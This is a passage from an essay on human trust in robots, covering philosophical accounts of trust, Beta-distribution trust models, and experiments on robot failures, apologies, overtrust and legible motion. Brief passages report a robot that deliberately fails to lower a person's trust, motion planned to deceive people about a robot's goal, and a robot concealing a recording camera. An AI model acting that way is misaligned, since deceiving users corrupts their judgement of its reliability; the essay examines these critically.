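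Jilles Smids objected in 2020 that behaviour supports a conclusion about a mind only if the mind is the best explanation of the behaviour, so we can't ignore how robots differ from people in their design. When a carer stays late to cool a woman's scald, concern for her is a good explanation, partly because he is human too. When a robot asks her how she slept, a simpler explanation is that its designers expected customers to like the question. The same behaviour can therefore be stronger evidence of goodwill in a person than in a robot. Danaher's theory also requires the robot to behave roughly as a caring being does, and carrying tea is only a tiny part of that.

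Other philosophers think trust requires less than goodwill. Zanotti and colleagues mention work by Starke and others that defines intention weakly enough that an artificial system might have one, and Chen (2021) proposes an account of intentionality to answer several kinds of sceptic about trust in AI. On a weak enough definition, the drinks robot may well intend to deliver the cup, but it doesn't follow that it wishes the woman well.

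### Does trust need them?

Mark Coeckelbergh rejects the first premise and the view of trust behind it. Many theories start with separate individuals who assess one another and then decide whether to trust. He thinks the social relationship comes first and that trust is usually already part of it. A woman who has lived with a robot for a year may trust it through their daily dealings without ever assessing it. Coeckelbergh is more interested in how a robot appears to people than in what it is. If it appears to speak and act freely, as another person does, people can place what he calls virtual trust or quasi-trust in it. He also expects trust in robots to differ between cultures, since some give robots a larger place in ordinary life.

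Ryan replies that quasi-trust is misplaced trust, which can deceive people about what AI can do and obscure the responsibility of the companies that sell it. Coeckelbergh seems right about how trust often begins. But a confidence trickster also has a relationship with his victims and appears to them as a friend, so we can't tell from appearances whether trust is deserved. Coeckelbergh partly allows for this when he recommends adjusting people's expectations of robots, perhaps by changing how robots look. Sweeney (2022), in *Trusting social robots*, finds existing accounts of such trust inadequate and draws attention to its element of façade or deception.

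Safdari (2024), in *Toward an empathy-based trust in human-otheroid relations*, explains in more detail how a relationship with a machine could lead to trust. In this account, a person first feels empathy with the machine, and so perceives it as having a mind, or nearly so. Safdari calls such a machine an "otheroid". A long history of dealings with it can then turn the empathy into a basic form of trust, which does not come from judging the machine to be reliable. Safdari observes that the sceptics' arguments share a formula, in which trust is reliability plus something else that machines lack.

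Safdari disputes the argument that people feel disappointed by machines but never betrayed. As a claim about feelings, it is doubtful, because someone who has grown fond of a robot may well feel betrayed by it. Cogley's stricter test is whether it would be reasonable to feel betrayed, which no survey of feelings could settle.

This is also a problem for the empathy account. Guo's participants came to think the robot kinder even in the round when it made its mistake. If warm feelings can grow despite a mistake, trust based on them may have little to do with how the robot will behave, and it would then be unwarranted in Jacovi and Miller's sense. Safdari may be right about how people come to trust robots, but that doesn't show they have good reason to.

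*Should we Trust Social Robots?* (2025), an article in *Philosophy and Technology*, distinguishes trust from trustworthiness. It accepts that people can develop something resembling interpersonal trust in a social robot, because they perceive and treat it as trustworthy. It also agrees with sceptics that the robot seems to lack the properties that would make it trustworthy or untrustworthy. The article calls this trust without trustworthiness paradoxical, though it may be no stranger than fearing a harmless spider. It concludes that people should not trust social robots for now, because the robots could do harm that might leave a responsibility gap, meaning that nobody could properly be held responsible for it.

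That advice may be hard to follow if Coeckelbergh is right that people often can't help trusting. Cogley, who disagrees with Jones about whether trust resembles hope, treats trust as a kind of belief and contrasts it with entrusting, which is an action. The woman can decide whether to let the robot carry her tea, but she can't simply decide what to believe about it. A manufacturer has more control, since it chooses how friendly to make the robot seem.

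The point about responsibility gaps is also weaker than it looks. Ryan strongly opposes trusting AI, but he argues that developers remain responsible even for systems that learn and behave in ways their designers didn't foresee. He thinks it would be absurd for a car maker to deny responsibility for a crash because the car made its own decisions. If he is right, somebody is responsible for the scald whether or not the woman trusted the robot.

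### What depends on the answer

Part of the disagreement is about what the word "trust" means. Zanotti and colleagues remark that in everyday speech a person can naturally say that she trusts her scales or relies on her cardiologist. They also describe a definition of trust by Ferrario and colleagues that requires no motives. On this definition, a doctor who uses a medical AI system begins to trust it when she stops revising her opinion of how well it performs and just relies on it. The woman would trust her robot in this sense once she no longer looked up from her book as it crossed the rug. A drawback of the definition is that it also applies to her kettle.

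Zanotti and colleagues propose treating trust between people and trust in AI systems as two distinct notions with a common core. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers would call trust in robots coherent only if it shares important features with trust between people. The woman's attitude to the robot has some of these features, including an expectation that it will act as it should. The sceptics need only reply that "should" here refers to a standard for a product, as when we say that a kettle should switch itself off, and not to a duty the robot has towards her.

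If a robot can only be relied on and not trusted, people can still use its conduct to predict what it will do. Kant's neighbours could have recorded when he went out and worked out from that how far to rely on him. The woman can likewise learn from forty cups how far to rely on the robot. The test with the loosened tray would still work, but it would show whether her reliance was warranted rather than her trust.

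Even the sceptics' interest in motives has a counterpart for machines. Ryan repeats an example from the philosopher Nancy Potter, in which a sexist employer treats his female employees properly only because he fears legal sanctions. They can rely on him, but they need to know about that fear to judge for how long, since his behaviour may change if the law does. The woman has a similar reason to want to know why the robot slows down near her arm. It will probably still slow down next month if the cause is a mechanical limit on its speed, but it may not if the cause is a setting that the maker can change. Knowing the cause helps her predict what the robot will do in new circumstances, which is one of the things people want to know when they ask whether somebody means well.

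The idea of betrayal is harder to apply to robots. Tavani imagined riding in a self-driving car with a robot chauffeur, "Johnny-Bot". His wife urgently needs to get to hospital, but the robot won't drive through a red light because its job is to protect the passengers. Tavani wrote that he would feel let down, but that it would be unfair to accuse the robot of betrayal because its programming left it no freedom to do anything else. Ryan cites the story to support his own view. A harder case would be a robot that turned its face away from a woman's bed while a second camera went on recording her. Danaher has argued that a robot which conceals its capacities in this way does betray its user. The sceptics would agree that she had been wronged, but would say that the company had betrayed her by means of the robot.

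People sometimes blame robots. *Exploring the Situated Vulnerabilities of Robots for Interpersonal Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hannibal, 2022) cites studies of how people assign responsibility to a robot when something goes wrong. If robots can't be responsible, blaming one is a mistake, and it may do harm if someone scolds the robot instead of complaining to its maker.

A robot's promise to take more care would be worth less than a human carer's, because a carer who makes that promise gives himself a new reason to keep it. The robot's promise is true only if something in its software has changed, and the person it looks after would do better to ask what. She also cannot make the robot more responsible by showing faith in it, as a parent might hope to do by trusting a teenager with an important errand.

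People also give their friends the benefit of the doubt. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the view, which it attributes to Baker, that trusting a friend may require setting aside evidence of his guilt. Someone who did this might be loyal, even if the friend turned out to be guilty. The woman has no such reason to make excuses for a robot. If she finds the saucer wet three mornings running, she should conclude that something is wrong with the tray.

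## How trust changes as people watch a robot

If the woman in the chair finds one wet saucer after forty dry ones, how far her trust should fall depends on what she expected before the robot arrived, what she has seen it do since, and how much weight she gives a spill relative to a clean delivery. She then decides whether to leave the next cup to the robot or fetch it herself, and her choice affects what she sees next. Many experiments measure trust only once, so they miss this cycle. In *The dynamic nature of trust*, Rhim, Kwak and colleagues (2023) argue that researchers should study trust in robots as a process that develops, breaks down and recovers.

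### Counting successes and failures

The simplest way to put numbers on this process is to count. The woman can treat the robot's success rate as an unknown number between 0 and 1 and describe her uncertainty about it with a Beta distribution, a family of curves whose shape depends on two positive numbers, α and β. Roughly, α is her tally of successes and β her tally of failures. Her expected reliability is the mean of the curve:

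*α* / (*α* + *β*)

She needs a starting count in both tallies before she has seen the robot do anything. If she has no idea what to expect, she can start with one imagined success and one imagined failure, which makes her expectation 1/2. Ten deliveries without a spill raise α to 11 and her expectation to 11/12, or 0.92. If the robot then spills a cup, β becomes 2 and her expectation falls to 11/13, or 0.85.

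Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, allow failures to count for more than successes. (This is Yaohui Guo, not the author of the Delft thesis.) In their model, a success adds *w*<sub>s</sub> to α, a failure adds *w*<sub>f</sub> to β, and the mean predicts how much trust the person will report. If a failure weighs three times as much as a success, the same spill lowers the woman's predicted trust from 11/12 to 11/15, or 0.73.

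| | A failure counts once | A failure counts three times |
|---|---|---|
| After ten clean deliveries | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| After one spill | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Further clean deliveries needed to get back to 0.92 | 11 | 33 |
| Long-run level for a robot that succeeds 90% of the time | 0.90 | 0.75 |

The last row follows from a formula that Guo and Yang derive. If the robot succeeds with a constant probability *r*, predicted trust eventually settles at

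*r w*<sub>s</sub> / (*r w*<sub>s</sub> + (1 − *r*) *w*<sub>f</sub>)

whatever the person believed at the start, because real outcomes come to outnumber the imagined ones. So a woman who counts failures three times will never rate a 90% reliable robot at 0.9, however long she watches it. If her trust is an estimate of reliability, it is permanently too low.

Someone might defend her by pointing out that a scald does far more harm than a cup of tea does good. But the harm should enter into her decision, not her estimate. Let *b* be what a clean delivery is worth to her and *h* the harm of a spill. Compared with going without tea, depending on the robot is worthwhile when her expected reliability *p* satisfies

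*p* > *h* / (*b* + *h*)

If a spill is nine times as bad as a delivery is good, using the robot is worthwhile only when the chance of a clean delivery is above 0.9. After ten clean deliveries, an observer's estimate is just above that threshold, and one spill puts it below even if she counts the spill only once. If she counts it three times, she penalizes the robot twice for the same harm, because the threshold already reflects how bad a spill is.

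The threshold makes too little trust harder to correct than too much. If she trusts the robot too much, she keeps using it and will eventually see it spill something, but if she trusts it too little, she sends it away and never sees the deliveries that would have changed her mind.

Trust seems to fall faster than it grows, and the Beta model produces some of this imbalance even when people don't overreact to bad news. After ten clean deliveries, an eleventh raises the woman's expectation by less than 0.01, while a spill lowers it by 0.07, although the model weights them equally. Guo and Yang's equations imply that when the weights are equal and trust is above one half, a failure always moves trust further than a success would.

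Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people, with an average age of 24, who controlled four simulated drones while looking for threats in the drones' pictures. The drones' automatic alerts were 70%, 80% or 90% reliable, and participants reported their trust after each of 100 trials. To predict one person's trust, Guo and Yang used the data from the other 38, that person's first ten reports, and one in every ten of the later reports. The typical error was 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.10 for an older time-series model and 0.14 for a model called OPTIMo. The comparison put OPTIMo at a disadvantage, because Guo and Yang gave it only the drones' successes and failures and left out the human behaviour it normally uses.

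For most participants, failures did weigh more than successes, but the model didn't fit everyone. Some people's trust swung widely throughout (Guo and Yang call them oscillators), and four people reported very low trust almost all the time (disbelievers). Disbelievers would probably have distrusted better drones too, so their distrust, like blind faith, has little to do with how trustworthy the drones were.

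The model also assumes that the robot's ability never changes, that every task either succeeds or fails, and that the person learns the result at once. But a software update could change the robot's ability overnight, and a cup that arrives half full is neither a complete success nor a complete failure. *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales* (2024) addresses the third assumption by updating the trust estimate during a task, so predicted trust could begin to fall as soon as the tray tips at the rug.

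*TIP* (2023) models trust in teams of several people and robots. In this model, a person also learns from what others report. She compares a teammate's trust in the robot with her own and adjusts hers. The woman might do this when her daughter praises the robot. The model assumes that teammates report their trust truthfully, but a daughter who has just paid for the robot may not do so.

### Inferring trust from what people do

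A person's behaviour is also evidence of her trust. If the woman keeps grabbing the cup before the robot has put it down, she probably doesn't trust it much. Xu and Dudek (2015), in *OPTIMo*, used this idea to model the trust of a human supervisor who can take over from a robot. The model treats trust as a hidden state, one that can't be observed directly and can change from moment to moment. It assigns a probability to each possible level of trust and revises these as evidence comes in. *Trust-Aware Planning* (2021) lists four kinds of evidence: whether the robot succeeded, whether the person intervened, whether she reports that her trust has risen, fallen or stayed the same, and how she rates her trust from 0 to 1.

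A toy version with two levels of trust and invented numbers shows how an intervention counts as evidence. Suppose the robot's software puts the probability that the woman's trust is high at 80%. Suppose also that she grabs the cup on 5% of trips when her trust is high and on 40% when it is low. If she grabs the cup, Bayes' rule gives a new probability that her trust is high:

(0.8 × 0.05) / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.4) = 0.33

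If she leaves the cup alone, the probability rises only to 0.86, so one intervention changes the software's estimate much more than one uneventful delivery. An intervention can also be misleading, since she may have grabbed the cup because she was thirsty.

The woman is also trying to judge the robot, and when she intervenes she loses evidence, because she won't find out whether it would have set the cup down safely. It also isn't always clear whose fault a failure is. If she bumps the tray as she reaches for the cup, the spill is partly her fault. *Trust-based Multi-Robot Symbolic Motion Planning with a Human-in-the-Loop* (2018) accounts for this by combining OPTIMo with a time-series model and considering the joint performance of person and robot.

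A robot can also use an estimate of trust to plan its actions. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) describes a robot that clears a table with a person who may step in at any time. It moves low-risk objects first, such as plastic bottles, and leaves the wine glass until it estimates that the person trusts it enough not to intervene. The researchers tested the method on 201 people who worked with a simulated robot and 20 with a real one.

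The robot aimed for good long-term teamwork rather than maximum trust, and it sometimes failed on purpose to lower a person's trust. This could help someone who trusts a robot too much. But if the drinks robot dropped an empty beaker to make the woman more careful, she would learn something false about its grip, even if her trust ended up closer to the right level.

These models are hard to compare. In *Modeling Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, Rezaei Khavas, Ahmadzadeh and Robinette (2020) point out that most apply to one kind of robot or one way of working with it, and that researchers have no common scale for judging the models' accuracy.

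### When a robot fails, and how

Nearly all the models assume that performance matters most, and a 2021 meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues supports this. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Kalluri, 2026) reports that the meta-analysis found a correlation of 0.60 between a robot's performance and people's trust in it, compared with 0.45 for other attributes of the robot, 0.27 for the person's ability and 0.17 for features of the task. These second-hand figures call for some caution, because the paper gives the number of studies as 69 in one place and 142 in another. A correlation of 0.60 corresponds to about a third of the variation in trust, so other influences could account for much of the rest.

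Kalluri's own results come from a computer simulation in which programmed agents stand in for people. In one scenario, an unreliable robot succeeded at only 33% of its tasks but received an average trust score of 73 out of 100, the highest in any scenario. That result follows from the program's rules, and it would take an experiment with people to show whether they behave the same way.

In the Beta model, the timing of a failure affects the woman's expectation only temporarily. A spill on the first trip lowers her expectation from 0.50 to 0.33, more than twice the drop that the same spill causes on the eleventh. But after eleven trips with one spill, her expectation is 11/13 (about 0.85), whichever trip the spill happened on.

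Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012), in *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, studied timing by making a robot's autonomous control unreliable during different parts of a run. The drops affected people's trust, and how often and when they switched between control modes. Early drops affected switching differently from later ones. This difference fits the Beta model, in which a failure lowers trust more when a person has seen few successes. A proper test of the model's claim about order would compare people's trust at the end of runs with the same failures at different points.

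Desai and colleagues also found that participants' trust was more closely tied to their own actions than to the robot's performance. This is hard to reconcile with the meta-analysis. One possible reason is that people who share control with a robot find it hard to tell its errors from their own. The woman in the chair has less trouble with this because she isn't steering.

The Beta model also treats all failures alike, but people may not. *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (Violette, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports an online experiment in which 326 people bet on whether a robot arm would put a plastic bottle in a bin. Before each of three videos, participants staked $2 of their pay on either the robot or a coin toss, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers combined the two answers into a score from −5 (very confident in the coin) to +5 (very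 confident in the robot). The first video showed either a plain success or one of five failures, and for half the failures the robot went on to succeed in the same video. The mean score changed after the first video as follows:

| What went wrong | Change if the video ended there | Change if the robot then succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| It pushed the bottle without gripping it (a slip) | −3.40 | +0.23 |
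| It froze near the bottle (a lapse) | −2.46 | +1.60 |
| It put a marker pen in a mug (a mistake) | −1.68 | +1.13 |
| It put a stapler in the bin (a mistake) | −0.67 | +0.61 |
| It put a reusable flask in the bin (a mistake) | +0.19 | +1.93 |

A plain success raised the score by 1.31. Violette and colleagues conclude that people mind clumsiness and freezing more than they mind a robot smoothly doing the wrong thing. The evidence for a difference between the five failures is weak, because it missed the researchers' threshold after they corrected for running several tests. They also found no significant difference between a plain success and a success straight after a failure.

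People revise their trust based on what they think they saw, which explains the result for the flask. Of those who saw the robot throw it away, 42% thought the robot had done its job. A smooth movement towards the right bin was easy to mistake for a success.

This leniency could be dangerous in a home. If the drinks robot smoothly brings the woman another person's tablets, she may not notice the mistake. She will notice a dropped cup, although the wrong tablets could hurt her more.

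After two more videos of success, 95% of participants bet on the robot with a confidence of at least 3. Those whose first video showed only a failure averaged 3.88, against 4.58 for those whose first video showed a success, so the failure still had some effect. But every group ended above its starting score. With equal weights, the Beta model predicts that one failure and two successes will raise trust overall only if the person first put the robot's chance of success below two thirds. If each failure counts as much as three successes, that limit drops to 40%. Perhaps participants began with low expectations, or gave the later videos more weight than the first.

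The bets are an unusually good measure because participants had money at risk and had to choose whether to depend on the robot. But participants couldn't step in. Violette and colleagues point out that a person who sees a real robot reach for the wrong object may stop it before it can correct itself, and would then remember only the mistake. The researchers also didn't tell participants that a human operator was controlling the arm in all the videos, so participants were betting on the operator's skill.

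### Apologies and second chances

The Delft experiment with block figures couldn't separate the effect of the apology from that of the good round that followed it. Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, measured trust right after an apology, before the robot did anything else. Thirty students at Virginia Tech worked with a four-legged robot that had an arm and a small screen for a face. In one task, they built a wall of foam bricks and sent the robot to fetch the pieces they lacked. In the other, the robot went to count the bricks in a storage area. The students rated their trust from 0 to 100, and the means were as follows.

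| | Fetching bricks | Counting bricks |
|---|---|---|
| After a success, with a happy face | 76.5 | 74.2 |
| After a failure | 57.0 | 54.1 |
| After a sad face, an apology and a request for a second chance | 65.6 | 61.8 |

Before interacting with the robot, the students gave it a trust rating of 65.3 based on a short document about what it could do. The apology restored 44% of the trust lost after the failure in the fetching task and 38% in the counting task. Ratings of the robot's friendliness and communication recovered most. In the fetching task, ratings of its competence rose only from the low 50s to the low 60s.

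The apology may not explain all of this, because the experiment had no comparison group that saw the failure without an apology. Some people's annoyance may have faded, or they may have guessed what the researchers hoped to see. The students also considered how often the robot had failed. After the first failure, 90% said they would give it a similar task again, and after the second, 63% said so. Those who refused often said that it had made two errors in two simple tasks.

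An apology doesn't repair a robot's gripper, so any trust the apology alone restores is unwarranted. If people had overreacted to the failure, an apology could still bring their trust closer to the right level, but only by luck. Several of the students most sceptical about robots seem to have shared this doubt about apologies, since they said that on a noisy building site they would rather have immediate action.

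The timing of an apology matters too. Nayyar and Wagner (2018) set out to explain an earlier finding from evacuations of a virtual building, in which a robot made a mistake and later asked people to follow it to safety. Apologies and promises to do better didn't work right after the mistake, but they did work when the robot made them as it asked people to follow. The later apologies and promises gave no better evidence of the robot's abilities. They may have worked because people still had them in mind when deciding whether to follow.

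Repeated failures seem to limit how much trust a robot can regain by talking. Kalluri cites a 2023 study by Esterwood and Robert in which a robot violated people's trust three times. None of the four strategies tested (apologies, denials, explanations and promises) fully restored its perceived trustworthiness.

### Trust that does not depend on conduct

A robot's manner can raise trust even when its help is no more effective. Heron and Lau (2026), in *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*, had people solve two puzzles with a small talking robot that worked without a hidden operator. In one, they had to identify a culprit among 24 suspects by asking the robot yes-or-no questions. One version of the robot did little more than answer questions, while the other also encouraged people and offered help when its software inferred that they were stuck or frustrated.

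When communication worked well enough, people reported more trust in the encouraging version, although their accuracy on the puzzles didn't differ reliably between versions. The study was a pilot, and the researchers couldn't assign everyone at random. Encouragement may also have benefits that accuracy doesn't measure. But the robot's sympathy was not a sign that it was better at solving puzzles.

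A robot's looks can mislead people before it has done anything. In a 2020 chapter on the gap between what people expect of social robots and what the robots can do, Bertram Malle and colleagues explain how looks, gaze and voice can suggest abilities a robot lacks. If the drinks robot has large eyes that turn towards the woman's arm, she will assume that it sees her arm. But the eyes may be pictures on a screen, and the robot may rely on a sensor near its wheels that can't detect anything above the seat of her chair. A robot that chats fluently about the weather may also fail to understand her when she shouts at it to stop.

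The test of warrant suggests an experiment in which technicians disconnect the sensor and leave the eyes working. If the woman still left her arm on the armrest as the cup arrived, her trust would not depend on the robot's ability to detect her arm. The technicians could also cover the eyes and leave the sensor connected. If she then pulled her arm away, her trust would have depended on the eyes.

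The best-known example of overtrust in a robot comes from a staged evacuation described in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016). A robot led each participant to a conference room. *People Trust Robots, Even When They Don't Inspire Trust* (Schneier, 2016) quotes an account of the set-up. The robot was labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side, a hidden researcher controlled it, and most of the 42 volunteers were college students. With some of them, the robot first went into the wrong room and circled twice. While the participants were in the conference room with the door closed, the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off an alarm. When the participants came out, the robot directed them away from the clearly marked exits.

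In the main experiment, all 26 participants followed the robot, although half of them had watched it perform badly a few minutes earlier. (Computerworld reported that all 26 had seen the earlier failure, but according to the paper's abstract only half had.) In smaller variations of the experiment, five participants saw the robot break down beforehand and still followed it. When it directed people to a dark room with furniture piled inside, two of them did as it indicated.

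Robinette and colleagues suggested several explanations, which the Christian Science Monitor reports in *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* The participants may have realised they were in no real danger, followed the robot out of politeness, or thought they had to follow it to complete the experiment. Students may also be more inclined than other people to trust technology. If the participants knew that the smoke was harmless, they weren't vulnerable and their behaviour doesn't measure trust. Only a mistake during the emergency itself persuaded people not to follow the robot, and some still followed it.

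The experiment resembles the test of warrant, except that the researchers varied the conduct people saw rather than the robot's underlying ability. Bad conduct made no difference to whether people followed the robot, which suggests that they followed it for some other reason. But following is a crude measure of trust, because participants who followed with doubts were counted the same as those who felt sure. The earlier failure may therefore have lowered people's trust without changing what they did.

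The participants may also have learned correctly from what they saw but started with far too high an expectation. Suppose a participant gave the words on the robot's side as much weight as twenty earlier evacuations, eighteen of them successful. Under the Beta model, one wrong turn would lower her expectation only from 0.90 to 0.86. She might also have thought that a guide robot would know where the fire was, which an exit sign can't show. If somebody had tested the robot in evacuations and found it reliable, her reasoning would have been sound and her trust externally grounded, but the only support for her trust was a label.

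A care robot could gain the same kind of authority from hospital colours and a name badge. If it tells the woman to sit back and keep her arm still while it sets down the cup, she may obey even if it has already spilled one that morning. A researcher could test how much of her trust comes from the uniform by repainting the robot, changing nothing else, and seeing whether she still obeys.

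## How a robot can make its conduct informative

To tell whether the drinks robot is steady or clumsy, the woman in the chair needs to see diagnostic conduct, which is conduct that a steady robot is much more likely to show than a clumsy one. Much of what the robot does is not diagnostic, since either kind would probably cross an empty room without spilling her tea.

### What a clean delivery is worth

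Statisticians express this idea as a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable a piece of behaviour is under two assumptions:

*LR* = *P*(behaviour, if the robot is trustworthy) / *P*(behaviour, if it is not)

Each time the woman sees the robot do something, she should multiply her odds that it is trustworthy by this ratio. If she starts undecided, at odds of 1 to 1, and sees conduct with a ratio of 3, her odds become 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. A ratio of 1 leaves her odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers them. Conduct is diagnostic when its ratio is well above 1.

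Suppose a trustworthy robot completes 99% of easy deliveries without a spill and an untrustworthy one completes 98%. Suppose the figures are 95% and 50% in hard situations, such as when the robot carries a full cup over the raised kitchen sill or she reaches across its path.

| | Easy deliveries | Hard situations |
|---|---|---|
| One success multiplies the odds by | 1.01 | 1.9 |
| One spill multiplies the odds by | 0.5 | 0.1 |
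| An unbroken run multiplies the odds by | 2.8 (100 deliveries) | about 600 (10 situations) |

If she starts at even odds that the robot is trustworthy, the hundred easy deliveries raise the probability to 73%, while the ten hard situations alone, without a spill, raise it to 99.8%. Even with one spill, the ten hard situations would multiply the odds by 32. She should allow for a spill, because a trustworthy robot has a 40% chance of at least one in ten hard situations. The Beta model doesn't account for any of this, because it adds the same amount for every clean delivery, easy or hard.

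Multiplying the ratios assumes that the observations are independent, but repeats of one situation are not. If the robot carries the same cup over the same sill ten times, whatever got it across the first time will probably get it across again. If the result were certain to be the same each time, ten crossings would multiply the odds by 1.9 rather than 600. She would learn far more if the robot faced ten different difficulties.

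These percentages are invented, and the woman can't know the real ones. But she can ask herself how often a bad robot would have done what she just saw, much as a taxi driver asks which signs a robber could fake. This also explains why rare events can matter so much. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) warn in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* that a single unexplained lunge may outweigh many normal trials. If a trustworthy robot lunges once in 100,000 trips and an untrustworthy one once in 1,000, one lunge divides the odds that the robot is trustworthy by 100, and restoring them would take about 450 easy deliveries without incident.

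### Showing people the situations that matter

Hard situations may take months to come up in ordinary use, but a maker can demonstrate them in an afternoon. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, proposed a way to choose them automatically. In most situations, a robot's next action hardly matters. For example, a self-driving car on an empty motorway can speed up or slow down a little. Huang and colleagues call a situation a critical state when the next action matters a great deal, such as when the car in front brakes hard and the self-driving car has to brake too.

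They give two ways to find these states in a robot that has learned its own policy, the rule that assigns a probability to each action in each state. One is to look for states where the policy strongly prefers a few actions. The other uses the robot's learned estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the total future reward from taking action *a* in state *s*. A state is critical if

max *Q*(*s*, *a*) − average *Q*(*s*, *a*) > *t*

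where the maximum and the average run over all the available actions and *t* is a chosen threshold. In other words, the best action is much better than a random one. Suppose the drinks robot can carry on, swerve or stop. In an empty hall it might value these at 10, 9.9 and 9.8, so the gap is only 0.1. With the woman's arm in its path the values might be −50, −20 and 10, a gap of 30. Huang and colleagues found the second method more reliable in practice.

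In the main experiment, 60 people judged two policies for steering a car on a simulated motorway. One policy had much less training and failed in some simple traffic situations that the other could handle, yet the two crashed at similar rates, once per 640 time steps and once per 700. If crashes happened at random at those rates, someone who only counted them would need to see about 700 crashes before the count favoured the better policy by 20 to 1. Some participants saw how each policy acted in ten of its critical states, while others saw a minute of driving or ten randomly chosen states. Participants then said how likely they were to take control in various situations.

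Only the people who had seen critical states were significantly more inclined to take control from the worse policy than from the better one, so their willingness to rely on a policy reflected its quality. Their trust ratings differed in the same direction, but not significantly. They were also less inclined than the other groups to take control from either policy. Seeing critical states therefore helped them tell the policies apart, but it may have left them trusting the worse one too much.

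The method selects states using the robot's own estimates, so it can leave out situations that matter. If the drinks robot hasn't learned that an arm on the armrest matters, the demonstration won't include one, and the woman will have to notice that it is missing. An earlier experiment by the same researchers suggests she might not. They showed 72 people sets of critical states from the video game Pong, some with a deliberate error. People's ratings fell sharply when they saw a paddle make the wrong move, but not when the set left out a situation that mattered.

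A paper in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) objects that such methods ignore what the viewer already believes. A viewer who already assumes that the robot stops at walls learns nothing from watching it stop at one, even at a critical moment. The paper proposes using a model of the viewer's beliefs to choose demonstrations.

A good demonstration after a software update would show where the new policy differs from the old. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, tested this with 280 people, who corrected a simulated agent as it collected coloured balls and avoided lava on a grid. After each of five rounds, most participants watched the old and new policies side by side and chose one. Some saw them on the board where they had just made their corrections, and others on the board where the two policies'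 scores differed most. When an update had made the agent worse overall, those who saw the board with the largest difference chose correctly 72.7% of the time. Those who saw the board they had just corrected did so 42.0% of the time, which is worse than chance, even though the researchers had warned everyone that updates can do harm.

The two groups were about equally satisfied with what they had been shown, so a maker can't tell which demonstration is better by asking customers which they prefer. But to pick the most revealing board, the system first had to compare the policies' scores. A maker who can make that comparison for the drinks robot already knows that its new software spills more at the sill, and the woman depends on the maker to show her.

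### Movement that reveals an aim

A robot can also make every trip more informative by moving so that people can see what it is trying to do. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, distinguished predictable motion from legible motion. Motion is predictable if it matches what someone who knows the robot's goal would expect, and legible if someone who doesn't know the goal can quickly work it out. Their experiments supported the idea that the two properties can conflict.

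Pagliarani and colleagues give the example of an arm that may be about to hand someone a cup or set it down. If the table is next to the woman's hand, the shortest paths to both may look the same until the last moment. A robot that swings wide towards the table takes an odder route, but she knows sooner that she can leave her hand where it is. Their measure of legibility is

*M* = ∫ *w*(*t*) *p*(*t*) d*t* / ∫ *w*(*t*) d*t*

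where *p*(*t*) is the probability that an observer gives to the robot's true goal after watching until time *t*, and the weight *w*(*t*) falls over time so that early recognition counts for more. There is a limit to how much exaggeration helps. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, found that beyond a certain departure from the expected path, people became confused and less confident that they knew the robot's intent.

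People predict a robot's next action better from words than from its body movements, at least on video. In *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026) showed 210 people short clips of a four-legged robot and asked what it would do next. With no signal, people were right about 14% of the time, no better than guessing among the six possible answers. Leaning and other body movements raised this to 44%, lights to 58%, spoken phrases to 82% and written phrases to 88%. Body movements made people slightly less confident even though their predictions were more accurate. This brought their confidence closer to their accuracy, because without a signal they had been far too confident.

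Ratings of how much people would trust the robot to move safely didn't differ significantly between the signals. In some clips the robot gave contradictory signals, such as leaning left while its display showed a right turn. These contradictions lowered trust only slightly, although at least one of the signals must have been false.

A legible robot also lets people correct its mistakes about them. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) describes a system in which a person and a robot share control, and the robot guesses the person's goal. When the robot's motion made its guess visible, people could see that it had guessed correctly, so they handed over control earlier. Their effort fell by 27%, though the task took 12% longer.

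Seeing what a robot aims at matters because people judge its aims and its abilities separately. In *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks*, Xie, Bodala and colleagues (2019) had 400 people decide whether to let a simulated drone choose where to search for targets. The drones differed in how well they coped with bad weather and in how much risk they took. Participants then made the same decision about mapping and firefighting, without seeing any results. Their choices depended on what they had concluded about the drone's ability and its attitude to risk, not only on how much they trusted it overall. Similarly, if the robot spills something because its grip is weak, the woman has reason to worry about it handling anything heavy. If it spills something because it was hurrying, she has reason to worry about any task where it might hurry.

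Legible motion is weak evidence of trustworthiness on its own, because a maker can add it to a clumsy robot. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) reports results suggesting that such motion can increase people's trust and comfort, and it extends the same mathematics to motion that deceives them about the robot's goal. Legible motion is useful to the woman because she can check it against what the robot does next. If the robot veers towards the table and sets the cup down there, it has kept to the aim it displayed. If it often veers towards the table but ends up at her hand, she should stop relying on its movements.

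### Stating confidence and declining a task

Before each trip, the robot could also report how sure it is of avoiding a spill. If it says 90%, she can check the claim by counting how often it succeeds. Suppose the robot succeeds either 90% of the time, as it claims, or only 60%. Each clean trip then multiplies the odds that its reports are accurate by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, and each spill multiplies them by 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. Nine clean trips and one spill raise the odds almost tenfold, so a robot that gives honest estimates can gain trust even though it sometimes fails. Six clean trips and four spills divide the odds by about 22.

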